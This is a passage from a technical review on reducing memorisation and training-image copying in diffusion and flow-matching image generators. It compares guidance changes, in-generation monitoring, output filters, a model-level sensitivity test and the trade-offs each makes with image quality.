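The first large reduction in similarity, from 0.547 to 0.356, hardly changes the preference score. Reducing similarity further, to 0.209, lowers the preference score much more. But the first reduction leaves many copies. At another setting with an average similarity of 0.363, half of all batches of four images still contained at least one image with a similarity score above 0.5.

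Joo and colleagues also tested whether their method simply weakens guidance. Using a related version of the method, they changed only the strength of the guidance, and similarity fell to 0.499. When they changed only the direction, it fell to 0.343. Changing the direction therefore reduced similarity more than changing the strength.

How much intervention is needed depends on the prompt. *Broken Memories* (2026) monitors Stable Diffusion 1.4 during generation and intervenes when signs of memorisation appear. For mildly memorised prompts, limiting the size of the noisy latent was enough, and adding a second constraint damaged the image and even brought back traces of the memorised one. Strongly memorised prompts needed both constraints, so a single fixed setting would either damage some images or leave others copied.

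### Finding copies and models that copy

A filter compares each finished image with the stored training images and rejects close matches. It leaves the accepted images unchanged but takes extra computing time. If a share p of the outputs for a prompt are copies, the generator needs 1/(1 - p) attempts per accepted image on average, which is two when half of the outputs are copies and 100 when 99% are. For strongly memorised prompts, a filter therefore works best together with a change to the prompt. The filter also needs access to the training images, and it misses copies that its similarity score doesn't detect, such as a template with a new design on it.

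When a system applies the kernel formula to known reference images, it can use the effective number of examples to detect likely copying before the image is finished. Curvo and colleagues switch their guidance off at a fixed time. A system could instead switch it off when the effective number falls below about two, so that the cut-off adapts to each set of references. This would not help with a single reference or with near-duplicates.

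*The Geometry of Memorization* (Wang, 2026) proposes Finite-Time Spectral Sensitivity, a test of whole models that needs no training images. The test involves making a small random change to a half-finished image and letting the model complete both versions. The sensitivity is the size of the difference between the finished images divided by the size of the change, averaged over many pairs. It is close to zero if the model turns all nearby half-finished images into the same stored image.

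Wang divides a model's lowest sensitivity during the flow by the same figure for a reference model trained on plenty of data. In tests on images of up to 64 by 64 pixels, this ratio was low for models trained on very few images and reached about 1 at 1,000 training images. An auditor can compute the ratio without the training set, but needs a comparable model known to generalise, which would be hard to find for a commercial generator.

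Wang also used the size of the training set as a stand-in for memorisation instead of counting copies. Gu and colleagues' networks copied heavily after training on 1,000 images for long enough, so a ratio near 1 at that size may only reflect Wang's shorter training. Because the test averages over many paths, a large model that copies a few hundred images out of billions would probably pass.

### How much quality for how much novelty

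The effect of preventing copying on image quality depends largely on how much the generator copies to begin with. Bamberger and colleagues reduced copying and improved the FID at the same time on small training sets, where plain flow matching memorised everything. Zhou and colleagues' softening worsened the FID from 6.5 to about 8 on all of CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks rarely copy.

Large text-to-image models rarely copy, but they do so reliably for certain prompts, so it makes sense to treat only those. Joo and colleagues tried this with Wen and colleagues' detector, which flags prompts that change the predicted noise unusually strongly. They set its false-positive rate to 5% on ordinary prompts. The preference score fell by 0.13 on the ordinary prompts it flagged, but by less than 0.01 on average over all ordinary prompts. On 500 memorised prompts, average similarity fell from 0.549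 to 0.348. It fell further, to 0.208, when they treated every prompt, because the detector had missed some of the memorised ones.

Joo and colleagues also tested DeepFloyd IF, a generator that works on pixels and uses a different text encoder. They kept the settings from the first model for every test prompt. Copies of known templates fell from 39% of outputs to 20%, but the preference score dropped from 0.40 to 0.11, a larger loss than on the first model.
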